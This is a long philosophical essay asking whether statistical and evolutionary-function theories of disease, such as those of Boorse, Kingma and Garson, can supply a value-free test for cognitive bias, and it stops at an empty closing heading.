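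Boorse uses "disease" without implying that a condition is bad or should be treated. Cowpox is a disease, but catching it could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight might benefit a man by keeping him out of the infantry. Doctors also prescribe contraceptives and perform cosmetic surgery without thinking that fertility or an ordinary nose is a disease. Boorse reserves the word *illness* for diseases that incapacitate people, are bad for them, entitle them to special treatment, and excuse some of their conduct. He accepts that calling something an illness involves a value judgment, but holds that doctors can identify the underlying disease without one.

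### The same test for reasoning

Boorse says that his account applies to minds too, provided that there are standard mental functions. As *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* explains, a "part" in his theory can be a mental module as well as an organ or a cell. The corresponding test for reasoning would be:

*A disposition to reason or choose in some way is a bias if it contributes less to goal G than is typical in class C, by more than cut-off K.*

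Suppose the goal G is keeping one's savings, the class C is adults in the same country, and the cut-off K separates off the worst-performing 2%. A man who sends money to everyone who writes to say he has won a lottery would count as biased, and an investigator could show this from bank records. Although the wording of the test contains no value, a different goal, class or cut-off would have given a different result, so the test is value-free only if facts settle all three.

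### Which goal

Boorse thinks that biologists can discover an organism's goals by observing what it pursues. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, defends a similar view, arguing that natural selection, not human preference, makes passing on genes the highest goal of organisms, and that survival and reproduction come very close to that goal. This gives biologists a good reason to study the body with those goals in mind, but it is much less clear that someone giving advice should adopt them.

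Suppose a woman decides not to have children because she would rather spend her life sailing. She has thought about it for years and never regrets it. If she is childless because her desire for children is unusually weak, the test counts that weak desire as a bias, because it contributes less to reproduction than is typical. If her desire is ordinary and she chose this life after weighing her circumstances, a defender of the test might say that nothing in her is working badly, since Boorse's theory concerns what each part is able to do. Even the weak desire might not count as a bias if childlessness also lengthened her life. Hausman says that Boorse's theory does not settle whether a trait is a disease when it helps survival at the expense of reproduction, as when an operation stops a female octopus from starving herself while tending her eggs.

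Boorse accepts the parallel result for sexual desire. He argues that homosexuality may be a disease because one of the normal functions of sexual desire is to promote reproduction. But he denies that this gives anyone a reason to change. He holds that normality is useful only as a means, and that we may always ask "what is in it for us that we already desire".

This answer works better for disease than for bias. A doctor can use "disease" as a neutral term and decide separately whether to do anything about it. A bias, however, is a departure from a standard that someone's judgement or choice *ought* to meet. If the sailor has no reason to change her unusual desires, the test hasn't found a bias.

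Boorse also explains why the gap between "abnormal" and "bad" is usually small in bodily medicine. Working kidneys help people do almost anything they want, whereas desires favour some projects over others. A good memory is like a working kidney because it helps with almost any project. Patience, partiality towards one's family and willingness to take risks are much closer to desires, and people disagree about these dispositions most often.

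Someone could replace survival and reproduction with another goal, such as having true beliefs. Facts would still determine how well a disposition serves that goal, but they would do so for any goal. Hausman points out that the blood vessels in a malignant tumour may be highly efficient at helping the tumour grow while they shorten the patient's life. Similarly, a salesman's habit of forgetting his failures may help his confidence but harm his forecasts. To call the habit a bias, someone has to decide that the forecasts matter more. The test could instead use the salesman's own goals, but then the tester must already know what he values, which his behaviour alone cannot reveal.

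### Errors that nearly everyone makes

Some diseases are so common that having them is typical. Boorse's own examples are tooth decay and minor irritation of the lungs. A theory that defines disease as departure from the typical seems to imply that these conditions are not diseases.

This is an awkward exception in medicine but close to the normal case in reasoning, because psychologists usually apply the word "bias" to patterns that many or most people show. If most students in the chocolate experiment let two digits influence their bids, that influence is typical of students, and only those who were swayed unusually far would count as biased. Most people who answer the Linda problem, a well-known puzzle, break a basic rule of probability, and the test would not count that as an error.

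Boorse's early solution was to add a clause that counts a common condition as a disease if it is mainly due to a hostile environment, as tooth decay is. He suggested that most or all cultures might injure children's minds by filling them with, among other things, "absurd prejudices about reality". A superstition that everyone had learned from their neighbours could therefore count as a defect, while an influence like anchoring could not if it comes from the way all human brains are built.

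The clause is hard to apply to minds. Children get both superstition and arithmetic from other people. To call superstition an injury and arithmetic an education, we would have to compare each with how children would reason without it, and no child grows up without any culture. We would also need a goal that arithmetic serves and superstition doesn't. True belief is such a goal, but getting along with superstitious neighbours may not be.

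Boorse seems to have lost confidence in the clause. Schwartz reports that he later discussed dropping it, and according to *The dental anomaly*, he came to describe tooth decay as normal. The same article cites the most recent national survey, in which just over a third of adults in the United Kingdom had obvious decay, so it is not clear that decay is typical there. It is odd for whether someone has a disease to depend on the state of other people's teeth, and just as odd for whether he is biased to depend on how other people reason. Under the statistical test, if schools taught most people to ignore irrelevant numbers, a man who had left school too early for the lessons would become biased, even though he went on bidding exactly as before.

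Schwartz shows that the difficulty extends well beyond universal diseases. About 16% of people over 85 have dementia of the Alzheimer's type, and more than 17% of men over 70 have serious urinary problems from an enlarged prostate. Neither condition has a clear environmental cause. If only the lowest 2% or so count as diseased, the test would classify most of these people as healthy. It would also classify the lowest 2% as diseased in a group where everyone's heart works well. Similarly, it would classify a few people in a group of excellent forecasters as biased.

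### Kingma's objection to reference classes

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse has no value-free way to choose the groups he compares people with. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Boorse's theory gives a verdict on a person only relative to a reference class.
2. Different classes give different verdicts. If unusually heavy drinkers had a class of their own, damaged livers would be typical in it and would count as healthy.
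3. The theory therefore agrees with what we ordinarily think about health only if it allows some classes, such as those based on age and sex, and rejects others.
4. If the theory is value-free, facts must determine which classes it allows. Boorse can't reject heavy drinkers because they are ill, since his theory is supposed to tell us who is ill.
5. No facts determine which classes to allow.
6. Facts alone therefore do not determine who is healthy.

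To support the fifth claim, Kingma examines the words in Boorse's description of a reference class: "natural", "uniform" and "design". Diseases occur in nature just as sexes do. Being common can't make a class natural, because short sight is common while queen bees, which surely deserve their own class, are rare. Uniformity doesn't exclude people with a genetic syndrome, who can resemble one another closely enough for doctors to recognise them easily. Genes carry the "design" for Huntington's disease as well as for being male. Natural selection doesn't help either, because it maintains sickle-cell anaemia as well as differences in eye colour, and Boorse denies that a part's function depends on its evolutionary history. These arguments rule out the most obvious candidates, but they don't prove that no fact could settle which reference classes are right.

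Kingma then imagines a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it adds sexual orientation to the list of classes. Boorse's theory compares a gay man with all men of his age. His desires contribute less than is typical to reproduction, so his homosexuality counts as a disease. The rival theory compares him with other gay men, so he counts as healthy. Supporters of the two theories can agree about whom he is attracted to, how many children gay men have and how every organ in his body works. More research would not settle their disagreement, which is only about whom to compare him with. To decide whether homosexuality is a disease, they have to choose between the theories, and Kingma suspects that people do this by drawing on their ideas about normal sexual attraction. *Health as a Secondary Property* makes the same objection with sillier classes, such as people with the same post code,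 make of car or favourite colour.

Religion gives a close parallel for reasoning. Suppose a patient whose faith forbids blood transfusions refuses one, although his doctor tells him he will probably die without it. If G is survival and C is men of his age, his way of weighing the decision contributes far less to G than is typical, so he counts as biased. If C also takes religion into account, he is compared with other members of his faith, most of whom would also refuse, so he does not count as biased. Both versions of the test use the same facts about his beliefs, his chances and the number of people who share his faith. If his doctor uses the test to find out whether his refusal is an error or an expression of his values, her choice of class determines the answer.

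She could refuse to treat believers as a class. But if she accepts them as one, she will need a reason to reject habitual gamblers, among whom it may be typical to think that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Many people would want to accept the believers and reject the gamblers, most naturally because a person can care about faith for its own sake, whereas the gambler has made a mistake about probability. That reason relies on the distinction the test was meant to draw.

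### Can a naturalist justify the classes?

Boorse had already answered a similar objection to his choice of goals, and Kingma expects him to answer hers in the same way. He said that choosing to build a house of wood rather than concrete is an evaluative choice, but this doesn't make the concept of wood evaluative. Likewise, medicine could have been about something other than health, and "health" would still be a factual concept.

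Kingma accepts this point but thinks it leaves Boorse with a much weaker claim. Boorse's theory gives factual verdicts once someone has fixed the reference classes, but it can't settle whether homosexuality is a disease for someone who is unsure, because the choice of classes already assumes an answer. The same problem arises with the patient who refuses blood. His doctor can truthfully say that his way of deciding makes him more likely to die than other men his age, but he already knows this, and it doesn't show that he has made a mistake.

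*Health and Reference Classes* (Werkhoven 2020) describes a different analogy that Boorse later offered. One theory might define a mare as an adult female horse and another as an adult female mammal. We find out which is right by looking at how people use the word, which involves no values. Boorse says we should choose between theories of disease in the same way, by looking at how medical professionals use "disease". Werkhoven sides with Boorse but doubts that this will persuade critics, who can reply that professional usage may itself reflect what doctors value.

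Werkhoven offers three better defences. One is that Kingma's charge of circularity rests on confusing what a definition means with the reasons for accepting it. Philosophers test theories of causation against clear cases of cause and effect, and nobody calls that circular. Boorse can similarly choose his classes because they give the right results in clear cases of disease. This seems correct, and it answers part of Kingma's fourth claim. But it also limits the theory's usefulness to the extent that clear cases are available. Reasoning has some, such as the man with the lottery letters, but theories that give the same result for him can still give different results for the patient who refuses blood.

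Werkhoven also denies that judgements of disease begin from what people dislike. People sometimes welcomed cowpox, which is a disease, and often dislike being short, which isn't. He concludes that disease is a real feature of organisms, and that species, sex and age are the right classes because no others capture it. This argument has some force for bodies, since doctors in very different societies could agree that a cancerous lung is diseased. The same independence from people's values is harder to find in judgements about reasoning, since people who disagree about religion also tend to disagree about whether dying for it is an error.

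Werkhoven's last defence is that scientists prefer simple theories that fit the clear cases, and Boorse's theory is simpler than Kingma's rival because it uses one fewer reference class. He admits that a slight advantage in simplicity is not conclusive when two theories disagree only about a disputed case. He therefore adds a rule that a condition can't define a reference class if it makes sense to ask whether that condition is a disease. To find out whether short sight is a disease, for example, we have to compare short-sighted people with others, because we would learn nothing by comparing them only with one another. It makes no sense to ask whether being female is a disease, so sex can still define a reference class.

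The rule would prevent the doctor from using believers as a class, since people can clearly ask whether a religious belief is an error. They can ask the same about unbelief, so both groups have to be compared with the whole population. Where G doesn't decide the matter, the majority sets the standard, and an unbeliever in a devout country may count as abnormal. The rule may also exclude age, which Boorse needs. Werkhoven thinks it odd to ask whether being in one's early forties is a disease, but he concedes that the question makes some sense for age in general, and some writers on medicine argue that ageing is a disease.

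Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposes allowing only natural classes whose shared features don't lower their members' prospects of survival and reproduction below the average for the species. This would exclude heavy drinkers without calling them ill. Kingma (2012), in a reply with the same title, points out that it would also exclude men, because women outlive them in nearly every society. Applied to religion, the proposal might allow a class made up of a faith whose members had large families and drank no alcohol, but it would exclude an order of celibate monks, regardless of how well anyone in either group reasoned.

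*A naturalist response to Kingma’s critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, from the University at Buffalo, argues that naturalists can justify both their classes and their goals without circular reasoning, arbitrary choices or reliance on values. Even if that is right about disease, it would not be enough for reasoning. A justification based on how organisms survive and reproduce would establish what is normal for human beings, but the sailor could accept it and still have no reason to want children.

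### How doctors choose a comparison for bones

Boorse dismissed the problem of rival classes partly because he thought doctors never face it. He wrote that rival concepts of disease "exist only in the minds of philosophers". In *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, Binney (2022) tests this claim against medical writing on osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones that becomes more common with age.

In 1994 the World Health Organization defined osteoporosis as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Doctors using this definition compare a woman of 75 with women in their twenties, although under Boorse's theory they should compare her with women her own age. Under the international standard since 2007, men over 50 are also compared with white American women aged 20 to 29, so a Japanese man's comparison group differs from him in age, sex and race.

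Binney finds that doctors chose these groups to predict fractures. Bones weaken with age in nearly everyone, so if 75-year-olds were compared only with each other, many women who are likely to break a hip would count as healthy. Men start with larger bones, but a man and a woman with the same measured density have about the same risk of a fracture. If each were compared with their own sex, the man would be diagnosed at a density that still counted as healthy for the woman. Many specialists thought this unreasonable, and Binney describes their view as an ethical intuition that people at equal risk should receive the same diagnosis.

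Boorse knew that osteoporosis was a difficulty. He suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the natural comparison for everyone older. But he recognised that this would make the menopause a disease. His suggestion also doesn't explain why doctors compare men with women.

In a follow-up on children, *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024), Binney reports that doctors also adjust for puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass, and that they calibrate these reference groups using what they already know about who is healthy. This evidence alone is weaker against naturalism than it may look. Werkhoven could reply that prior knowledge of health is factual knowledge, and a naturalist could say that doctors have confused a disease with a risk factor. But the second reply is difficult for Boorse, whose method is to describe how medicine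 uses the word "disease". And doctors wanted to predict fractures in particular because fractures are bad for people.

Financial advisers could face a similar choice. Suppose people become more trusting of strangers on the telephone as they age, and fraudsters take advantage of this. An adviser will find a client of 80 normal compared with other people her age, but unusually easy to cheat compared with people of 30. If the adviser wants to protect her savings, he has a reason to use the younger group, just as the doctors did. If the client says that she enjoys trusting people and can afford to lose a little, he may have a reason to return to the older group.

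### Where to draw the line

Mr. Smith's heart was healthy at 50% and diseased at 20%, so the cut-off must lie between the two. Boorse says that its exact position is an arbitrary convention, but he thinks this hardly matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. An arbitrary cut-off need not express a value, but the problems of common disease and healthy populations suggest that Boorse's cut-off should depend on what a condition does to people rather than on how many people have it.

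Schwartz proposes to consider both. He imagines two brain areas that help control movement and lose cells with age. Among men of 70, the lowest 30% for one area have symptoms of moderate Parkinson's disease, while for the other area only the lowest 2% do. Doctors would surely put the cut-off at 30% for the first and 2% for the second. Schwartz counts a consequence as negative if it significantly reduces an activity that has long been standard in the species, such as seeing or running. He doesn't let the patient's own wishes decide this, since a vain man might be upset that his heart was merely good.

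This works fairly well for hearts and eyes. It is harder to say which standard activities an anchored bid interferes with, since chocolate auctions are recent and the students who overpaid could still buy, sell and count. If we describe the activity more generally, as getting things for no more than they are worth, then almost any overpayment interferes with it, and the test's result depends on which losses are "significant". Schwartz admits that this word is somewhat ambiguous, and people who differ in how much they care about money will interpret it differently.

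Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, tries to find the cut-off in the organism itself. A part works well enough if it does what the next system up needs from it. When an adult is resting, the heart must pump about five litres a minute for the rest of the body to work properly. It must pump more when the adult is running, and Schramme says our "research interest" settles which level of activity to use as the baseline. Once that is settled, the amount of blood required is a matter of fact. Similarly, how accurately someone must judge prices when managing a household budget depends on whether the aim is to avoid bankruptcy or to retire at 50.

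### Comparing dispositions without a line

Hausman argues that the line between health and disease matters less than Boorse's critics suppose. He develops an idea from Schroeder's *Rethinking Health*, which compares health with height. We can say that one person is taller than another without deciding who is tall. On Hausman's account, one way for a part to work is more *efficient* than another, with respect to some goal, if it makes the part's system more likely to achieve that goal. If George can walk only two blocks before the pain in his hip becomes unbearable and Peter can walk for miles but can't jog, Peter's hip is healthier. We don't need a cut-off to see this, and it would still be true if most people had hips like George's.

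This removes the problem of errors that nearly everyone makes. Suppose a student wants to buy chocolates only when they cost less than they are worth to him. He will achieve this more often if he ignores the last two digits of his social security number, even if everyone else is swayed by theirs. The comparison assumes that the chocolates have a definite worth to him, which Ariely and colleagues' results put in doubt. Even if they have no definite worth, he may still have another goal that anchoring frustrates, such as having money left at the end of the month.

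Hausman's comparisons depend on the environment as well as the goal. He remarks that a mildly overactive thyroid could be an advantage where there are too many fast-food restaurants. Trusting strangers may work well in a village and badly on the phone. Goals can also conflict. Hausman asks how anyone could rank colour blindness, astigmatism and short sight by their effects on the eyes, and accepts that judgements about well-being are bound to influence which comparisons we prioritise. An entrepreneur who overestimates her chances makes worse forecasts than a realist but may persist longer after a failure. We can establish both effects and still not know which disposition is better for her.

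Hausman agrees that people sometimes need to draw a line for practical purposes, such as deciding who qualifies for disability payments. A bank also needs one to decide whether to delay a customer's suspicious payment. But the bank can set its threshold openly as a decision about what to do, without presenting it as a discovery about who is biased.

What remains of the statistical test is useful when a person's goal is not in dispute. If a customer says she wants to keep her savings, the bank can tell her how much she has lost by answering unexpected calls, and how much less she would probably have lost by hanging up. It could add that most customers her age lose less, which might help her see that hanging up is feasible, but hanging up would be good advice even if they all lost more. The sailor would learn from a similar comparison only that someone with her preferences is less likely to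 have children, which is what she intends.

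## The functional test: error as a mechanism failing at its function

Under the functional test, a disposition is a bias when it comes from a mental mechanism that fails to perform its function. A pattern can therefore be a bias even if nearly everyone shows it, which the statistical test did not allow. Similarly, if everyone's heart began to fail, everyone would be ill, even though failing hearts would then be typical. Whether the functional test avoids value judgements depends on what determines a mechanism's function.

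### Three meanings of "function"

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it, called its *selected function*. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of a zebra's stripes. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, which is partly why zebras have stripes today. The function of the stripes is therefore to deter flies. The stripes may also attract tourists, but that is a side effect because it played no part in their evolution.

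A *causal-role function* is what a part contributes to a system that someone has chosen to explain. An economist could say that bidders' susceptibility to anchoring contributes to an auction house's profits, and a debt counsellor could say that the same susceptibility contributes to one bidder's overdraft. Etxeberria (2016), in *Biological Organization and Pathology*, reports the criticism that such descriptions presuppose a vantage point, because someone must first choose which behaviour is worth explaining. Causal roles can't supply a factual standard of error, since the susceptibility performs both roles well.

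An *organisational function* is what a part contributes to keeping the organism going, whatever the part's history. If a heart formed by chance yesterday and its pumping now keeps a body alive, pumping is its function. This standard can be factual, but like Boorse's goals it judges a mind by how well it keeps its owner alive. By this standard, a volunteer who takes a lifeboat out in a storm would do better to stay at home. *Rethinking Functions* defends a longer list of biological goals, which includes reproduction, development and helping. On that list, the volunteer's courage serves the goal of helping but endangers survival, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a rescue.

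### A factual standard of malfunction

Selected functions look more promising because they depend on the past. A heart's function depends on what hearts did for our ancestors, so a heart can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. Whether it has that function and whether it can perform it are both matters of fact. Garson maintains that a trait's function doesn't depend on "anyone's values, goals, or research agendas".

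Philosophers of psychiatry have wanted such a standard for political as well as theoretical reasons. Psychiatrists in the Soviet Union diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, quote an argument by Paul Griffiths and John Matthewson that those psychiatrists made a biological error if disease requires a broken mechanism, whatever Soviet society thought of dissent, but not if disease is purely a social matter. Wakefield uses selected functions for much the same purpose, although he adds that a disorder must be harmful.

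The corresponding test for reasoning would be:

*A disposition to reason or choose in some way is a bias if it comes from a mechanism that fails to produce the effect for which natural selection preserved it.*

This test is stated without a reference class. Smith (2022), in *A Critique and Refinement of the Wakefieldian Concept of Disorder*, argues that it still depends on statistics, because biologists can identify a natural function only by learning what is common in the species. But Garson describes a wading bird, the ruff, in which about 1% of males look like females. Selection can keep a form that rare in a population, and the unusual features of these males still have functions. So how common a trait is may be good evidence about its function without determining it.

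Smith also discusses an objection by Scott DeVito, who says that choosing natural function as the criterion, instead of quality of life or freedom from pain, is itself a value judgment. Smith replies on Wakefield's behalf that "natural function" can simply describe whatever persisted through natural selection. This reply defends the test's wording as value-free but doesn't explain why anyone should choose the test. If a helper tells a man that he is biased because his mind isn't doing what it did for his ancestors, he can reasonably ask why his mind should still do that.

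### Biases that work as selected

Suppose an animal sees a long thin shape in the grass. Running away from a stick costs it 1 unit of energy, staying beside a snake costs it 99, and running from a real snake costs nothing worth counting. If the probability of a snake is p, running costs (1 − p) on average and staying costs 99p. Running is cheaper whenever

99p > 1 − p, or p > 1/100.

If 5 in every 100 such shapes are snakes, an animal that always runs wastes 95 units per 100 shapes, while one that always stays loses 495. Natural selection therefore favours the animal that always runs, even though it is wrong 19 times out of 20.

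*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) develops this reasoning into *error management theory*. The theory predicts that when evidence is uncertain, and one kind of mistake regularly harmed our ancestors' reproduction more than the other, selection will favour mechanisms biased towards the less harmful mistake. In the paper's example, there are nine sticks for every snake, and a bite does up to 50 times as much harm as a needless flight. If it does 50 times as much, an animal should run even from a glimpse that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce.

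Haselton and Nettle apply the theory to many human biases. In experiments, people overestimate how often electric shocks accompany pictures of snakes, but not how often they accompany pictures of flowers or damaged electrical outlets. People judge a sound that is getting louder to be nearer than an equally distant one that is getting quieter. Men tend to rate a woman's sexual interest in them higher than she does. Haselton and Nettle attribute this to ancestral men having lost more offspring by missing a sexual opportunity than by courting a woman who wasn't interested. If these explanations are right, the mechanisms are doing what they were selected to do, so by the functional test none of them is biased.

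Some of the explanations are better supported than others. Researchers used the theory to predict some of the effects in advance, such as women's tendency to underestimate men's commitment, and this counts in its favour. But nobody has measured what mistakes cost our ancestors, so Haselton and Nettle have to argue from what seems plausible. They also admit that people underestimate their risk of illness, when the theory seems to predict caution. They interpret this as optimism about one's own efforts to stay healthy. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both caution and optimism about the same danger needs some independent check on the costs.

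The theory also covers two different cases, cautious behaviour based on accurate beliefs and beliefs that are themselves biased. Haselton and Nettle say that someone "adopts a belief" if they behave or reason as if it were true, so an animal that runs counts as believing there is a snake. But a hiker who correctly thinks there is a 5% chance of a snake, and steps back anyway, has made no mistake by any ordinary standard. McKay and Efferson argue that the theory's real novelty is the claim that beliefs themselves can depart systematically from what the evidence supports, and be useful because they produce cautious behaviour. They add that this claim requires some limit on people's ability to form accurate beliefs, since otherwise selection could have left the beliefs accurate and adjusted only the behaviour.

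When the belief itself is distorted, the functional test conflicts with most people's judgement. A man may wrongly believe, on weak evidence, that a colleague is flirting with him. If he acts on that belief, he may distress her and lose his job. But if Haselton and Nettle are right, nothing in him has malfunctioned.

### Mechanisms in a changed world

A taste for sugar probably served people well when sweet food was scarce and was usually ripe fruit. Now that sugar is plentiful, that taste contributes to obesity and tooth decay, although the tongue and brain respond to sugar much as they always did. Biologists call this *evolutionary mismatch*. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes more easily than cars or electrical outlets, which are now far more dangerous to most of us.

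Mismatch doesn't always produce something that a helper would want to correct. In experiments with real money, many people cooperate with a stranger they will never meet again, even though cheating would earn them more. Haselton and Nettle suggest that this is partly because our ancestors usually did meet the same people again, so cheating was riskier than it is in a laboratory. If they are right, generosity to strangers and eating too many sweets both come from an old mechanism responding to a new situation. Many people who would like to lose their craving for sugar would be sorry to lose their generosity, but the history of the two mechanisms gives no reason to treat them differently.

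Philosophers disagree about whether mismatch counts as malfunction. Male glow-worms find females by their light, and street lighting makes the females hard to see. Matthewson and Griffiths treat this as a kind of dysfunction. Fagerberg and Garson object that the male's eyes are working exactly as they were selected to. If this were dysfunction, they argue, a frightened airline passenger watching a horror film would be ill, because fear evolved to help people escape and he is strapped into his seat.

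This seems right about the passenger, but it makes the test of little use for many of the cases that psychologists study. Perhaps anchoring comes from a mechanism that starts each estimate from a number the person has recently met, and such numbers were usually relevant in the past. Nobody has established this, but if it is correct, the students who bid more for chocolates resemble the glow-worms under the street lamp, and the functional test does not count even the clearest example of a bias as a bias.

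Cosmides and Tooby would welcome that result. In *Adaptationism* (2021), they accept that the methods of mathematicians, economists and philosophers are useful for evolutionarily new problems, such as doing science or understanding markets. But they argue that nothing justifies using those methods to measure human rationality, because they were developed for the wrong goals. It is fair to say that a mind is not defective for doing badly at tasks that no ancestor faced. But a woman choosing a pension has a modern goal. She wants to know whether her way of choosing will leave her poor at 80, and learning that her mind is not defective doesn't tell her that.

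### Reasoning that people learn

Skills such as choosing a pension or doing long division are too recent for natural selection to have preserved them, so on the simplest version of the theory they have no selected function and can't fail to perform one.

Garson avoids this by extending the theory to selection within a lifetime. If a baby discovers that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a quiet one, and cries that way from then on, bringing the father becomes the function of the piercing cry. On his general definition, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce, or to persist, more successfully than its rivals in a population. The extension risks including too much, since hard stones on a beach outlast soft ones, but withstanding the waves isn't the function of their hardness. Garson relies on the words "in a population" to exclude such cases.

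Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of function already covers traits that first appear during an individual's life, because a new trait can take its function from the mechanism that produced it. A learned habit could then have a function because natural selection preserved the capacity to learn.

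Both proposals give learned reasoning a function, but it may not be the one a teacher or adviser intends. Suppose a teacher praises quick answers, and a pupil learns to guess. On Garson's account, the function of guessing is to win praise, and it does this well even when the guesses are wrong. The functional test would count the guessing as an error only if the praise stopped.

The two proposals can also give different results. Haselton and Nettle recount an experiment in which B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food every 15 seconds regardless of what they did. Some pigeons developed rituals, such as walking in a circle, as if the ritual produced the food. Because the ritual never produced food, doing so doesn't seem to be its function on Garson's definition, so the ritual can't fail at it. On Millikan's approach, the ritual might inherit that function from the bird's capacity to learn what brings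 food, and so it would fail every time. People acquire superstitions in similar experiments, and whether the test counts these as biases depends on which theory of function the tester prefers.

### What selection preserved and what people want

These difficulties all arise because natural selection tends to preserve whatever spreads genes, while people want many other things. Haselton and Nettle say that the mind is designed for fitness "maximization, not truth preservation". In *Individual differences in reasoning*, Stanovich and West (2000) distinguish *evolutionary* rationality, which serves the genes, from *normative* rationality, which serves the person's own aims. According to *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001), Stanovich and West hold that slow, deliberate thinking has mainly to do with normative rationality.

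If a mechanism's selected function can differ from what serves the person, the mechanism may perform that function and defeat what the person wants, or fail at it and give the person something worth having. The man who misreads his colleague is an example of the first. Three familiar parts of life show how widespread such mismatches are.

Selection presumably preserved parental love because loved children were more likely to survive and have children themselves. The mother in the boat isn't thinking about that. She wants her daughter to live, and would still want it if she learned that the hospital had given her the wrong baby. Her love would then no longer spread her genes, but hardly anyone would call it a mistake, and adoptive parents love their children without any such mix-up. Conversely, suppose selection had shaped fathers to feel less for a sickly child, because giving food to the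 others did more for the family's genes. A father who noticed this coolness in himself might be ashamed of it and ask for help, even though, by the functional test, nothing would be wrong with him.

Contraception prevents sex from leading to reproduction, the effect that best explains why sexual desire exists. Yet in a couple who use it, sexual desire is usually working normally. They avoid having children by using their capacity to plan, which selection presumably preserved because it helped people raise families. If the absence of children counted as a malfunction, it would be hard to say which mechanism had failed. Fagerberg and Garson point out that the heart and liver also contribute to reproduction, so every organ in the couple's bodies would count as diseased. If nothing has malfunctioned, the couple are not in error by the functional test, and in this case most people would agree.

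One celibate monk may have ordinary sexual desires and resist them because of a vow, while another has none because a gland failed in his youth. On almost any theory, the second monk has a malfunction. He may regard it as a blessing because it lets him pray undisturbed, in which case a doctor who repaired the gland without asking him would make his body work better but leave him worse off by his own standards. The first monk has no malfunction, but he might prefer the second monk's condition to his own.

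A defender could say that these people are wrong about their own good, and that a life is better when its parts do what they were selected for. But that is a value judgement, and an unpopular one.

### The best use of limited computation

Another approach keeps the idea of a well-designed mind but drops the history. Thinking takes time and effort, so a reasoner who thought everything through would never finish breakfast. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths therefore judge a way of thinking by whether it makes the best use of limited computation. On their account, known as *resource rationality*, the best strategy is the one that maximises

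expected utility of the result − cost of the thinking.

Suppose a bidder starts from a number she has just heard, which is $8 too high, and each round of thought halves her error. Each dollar of error costs her a dollar, and a round of thought is as unpleasant to her as losing 75 cents. The first three rounds save her $4, $2 and $1. A fourth would save only 50 cents, so she should stop after the third, with her bid still $1 too high. An observer might call the remaining lean towards the number she heard a bias, even though thinking for more or fewer rounds would have left her worse off.

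Now suppose her sister finds a round of thought as unpleasant as losing $3. The sister should stop after one round, with her bid $4 too high. We can tell whether each woman stopped at the right point if we know how much she dislikes the effort, but we can't tell from the sister's bid alone whether she was careless or hates arithmetic. The formula takes a utility function as an input, and its answer depends on which one we use.

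If we take that utility function from the person, we are back to the problem of finding out what she wants. We could take it from evolution instead. Armstrong and Mindermann say this could in theory turn many biases into optimal behaviour for some ancestral range of environments, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

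Resource rationality still improves on a standard that ignores the effort thinking takes, because a helper who uses it won't criticize people for sensible shortcuts. The helper can also identify some errors without knowing everything a person wants. If two strategies take the same effort and one gives more accurate prices, a bidder who wants accurate prices has no reason to use the less accurate one.

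### How finely to describe a function

Even someone willing to judge people by the functions natural selection gave them would have to say what those functions are. The heart pumps, which circulates blood, which feeds the body's cells, which keeps us alive. Selection preserved hearts because of this whole chain. If an artery is blocked, the heart may still pump but fail to circulate blood, so whether it has failed at its function depends on which link we count as its function. Some philosophers accept that every link is equally a function and that we may choose whichever suits our interests, but that choice can bring in the values the test was supposed to avoid.

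The anchored bid raises the same problem. Each row of the table below describes what the mechanism behind it might be for.

| Possible function of the mechanism | What happened when the digits raised a student's bid |
|---|---|
| Start an estimate from a recently met number | It worked |
| Estimate an amount from relevant clues | It failed, because the digits were not a clue |
| Obtain goods on good terms | It failed if the student overpaid |
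| Help the student to survive and have children | It made almost no difference |

Fagerberg and Garson try to remove the choice. They argue that a part's function is only the first effect in the chain, the one it produces directly, and that later effects are benefits or functions of larger systems. One of their reasons is that different parts must have different functions. If keeping us alive were the heart's function, it would be the liver's function too. Another reason comes from medical treatment. When a woman can't conceive because her fallopian tubes are blocked, doctors don't say that her ovaries have failed, and a surgeon who operated on her ovaries would be treating the wrong organ.

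These are good reasons, and they make the test more definite. They also make it more lenient, because the first link is usually the one that still works. Fagerberg and Garson apply their view to beliefs by asking whether the function of the mechanism that forms them is to produce *true* beliefs or beliefs that fit what the person perceives. They imagine someone who hallucinates voices behind a closed door and concludes that people are there. They think this person's belief-forming mechanism is probably doing what it was selected to do, but with bad input. Their answer, which they reach through biology, is similar to that of the critic of Kelly's book, who preferred evidence to truth as the norm for belief.

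Naming the first link still leaves a choice about how to describe the signal. Fagerberg and Garson say that many mechanisms have the function of doing something *in response to* a signal, as a toaster heats up only when someone plugs it in and presses the lever. Such a mechanism fails if it stays idle when the signal comes or acts without it. Suppose an animal runs from a stick. Its alarm malfunctioned if the signal is a snake, but worked if the signal is a long thin shape. Fagerberg and Garson would presumably choose the shape, since that is what the eye can detect. But selection preserved the alarm because some of those shapes were snakes, so the history of selection fits both descriptions.

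Judgements of good and bad can affect the choice without anyone noticing. Newly hatched goslings form a lasting image of the first large moving thing they see, usually their mother, and then follow it. Wakefield imagines a gosling that sees a porcupine first, and says it has a dysfunction because it would go on looking for porcupines even if someone put it back beside its mother. Fagerberg and Garson answer that the mechanism did its job when it recorded the first large moving thing. They suspect that Wakefield's verdict depends on how badly life with a porcupine is likely to go, and ask him to imagine that the gosling instead saw a kind human, who fed it and gave it a longer life. The mechanism has done the same thing in both cases, so anyone who finds a dysfunction only in the first is judging the outcome.

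### Malfunction without error

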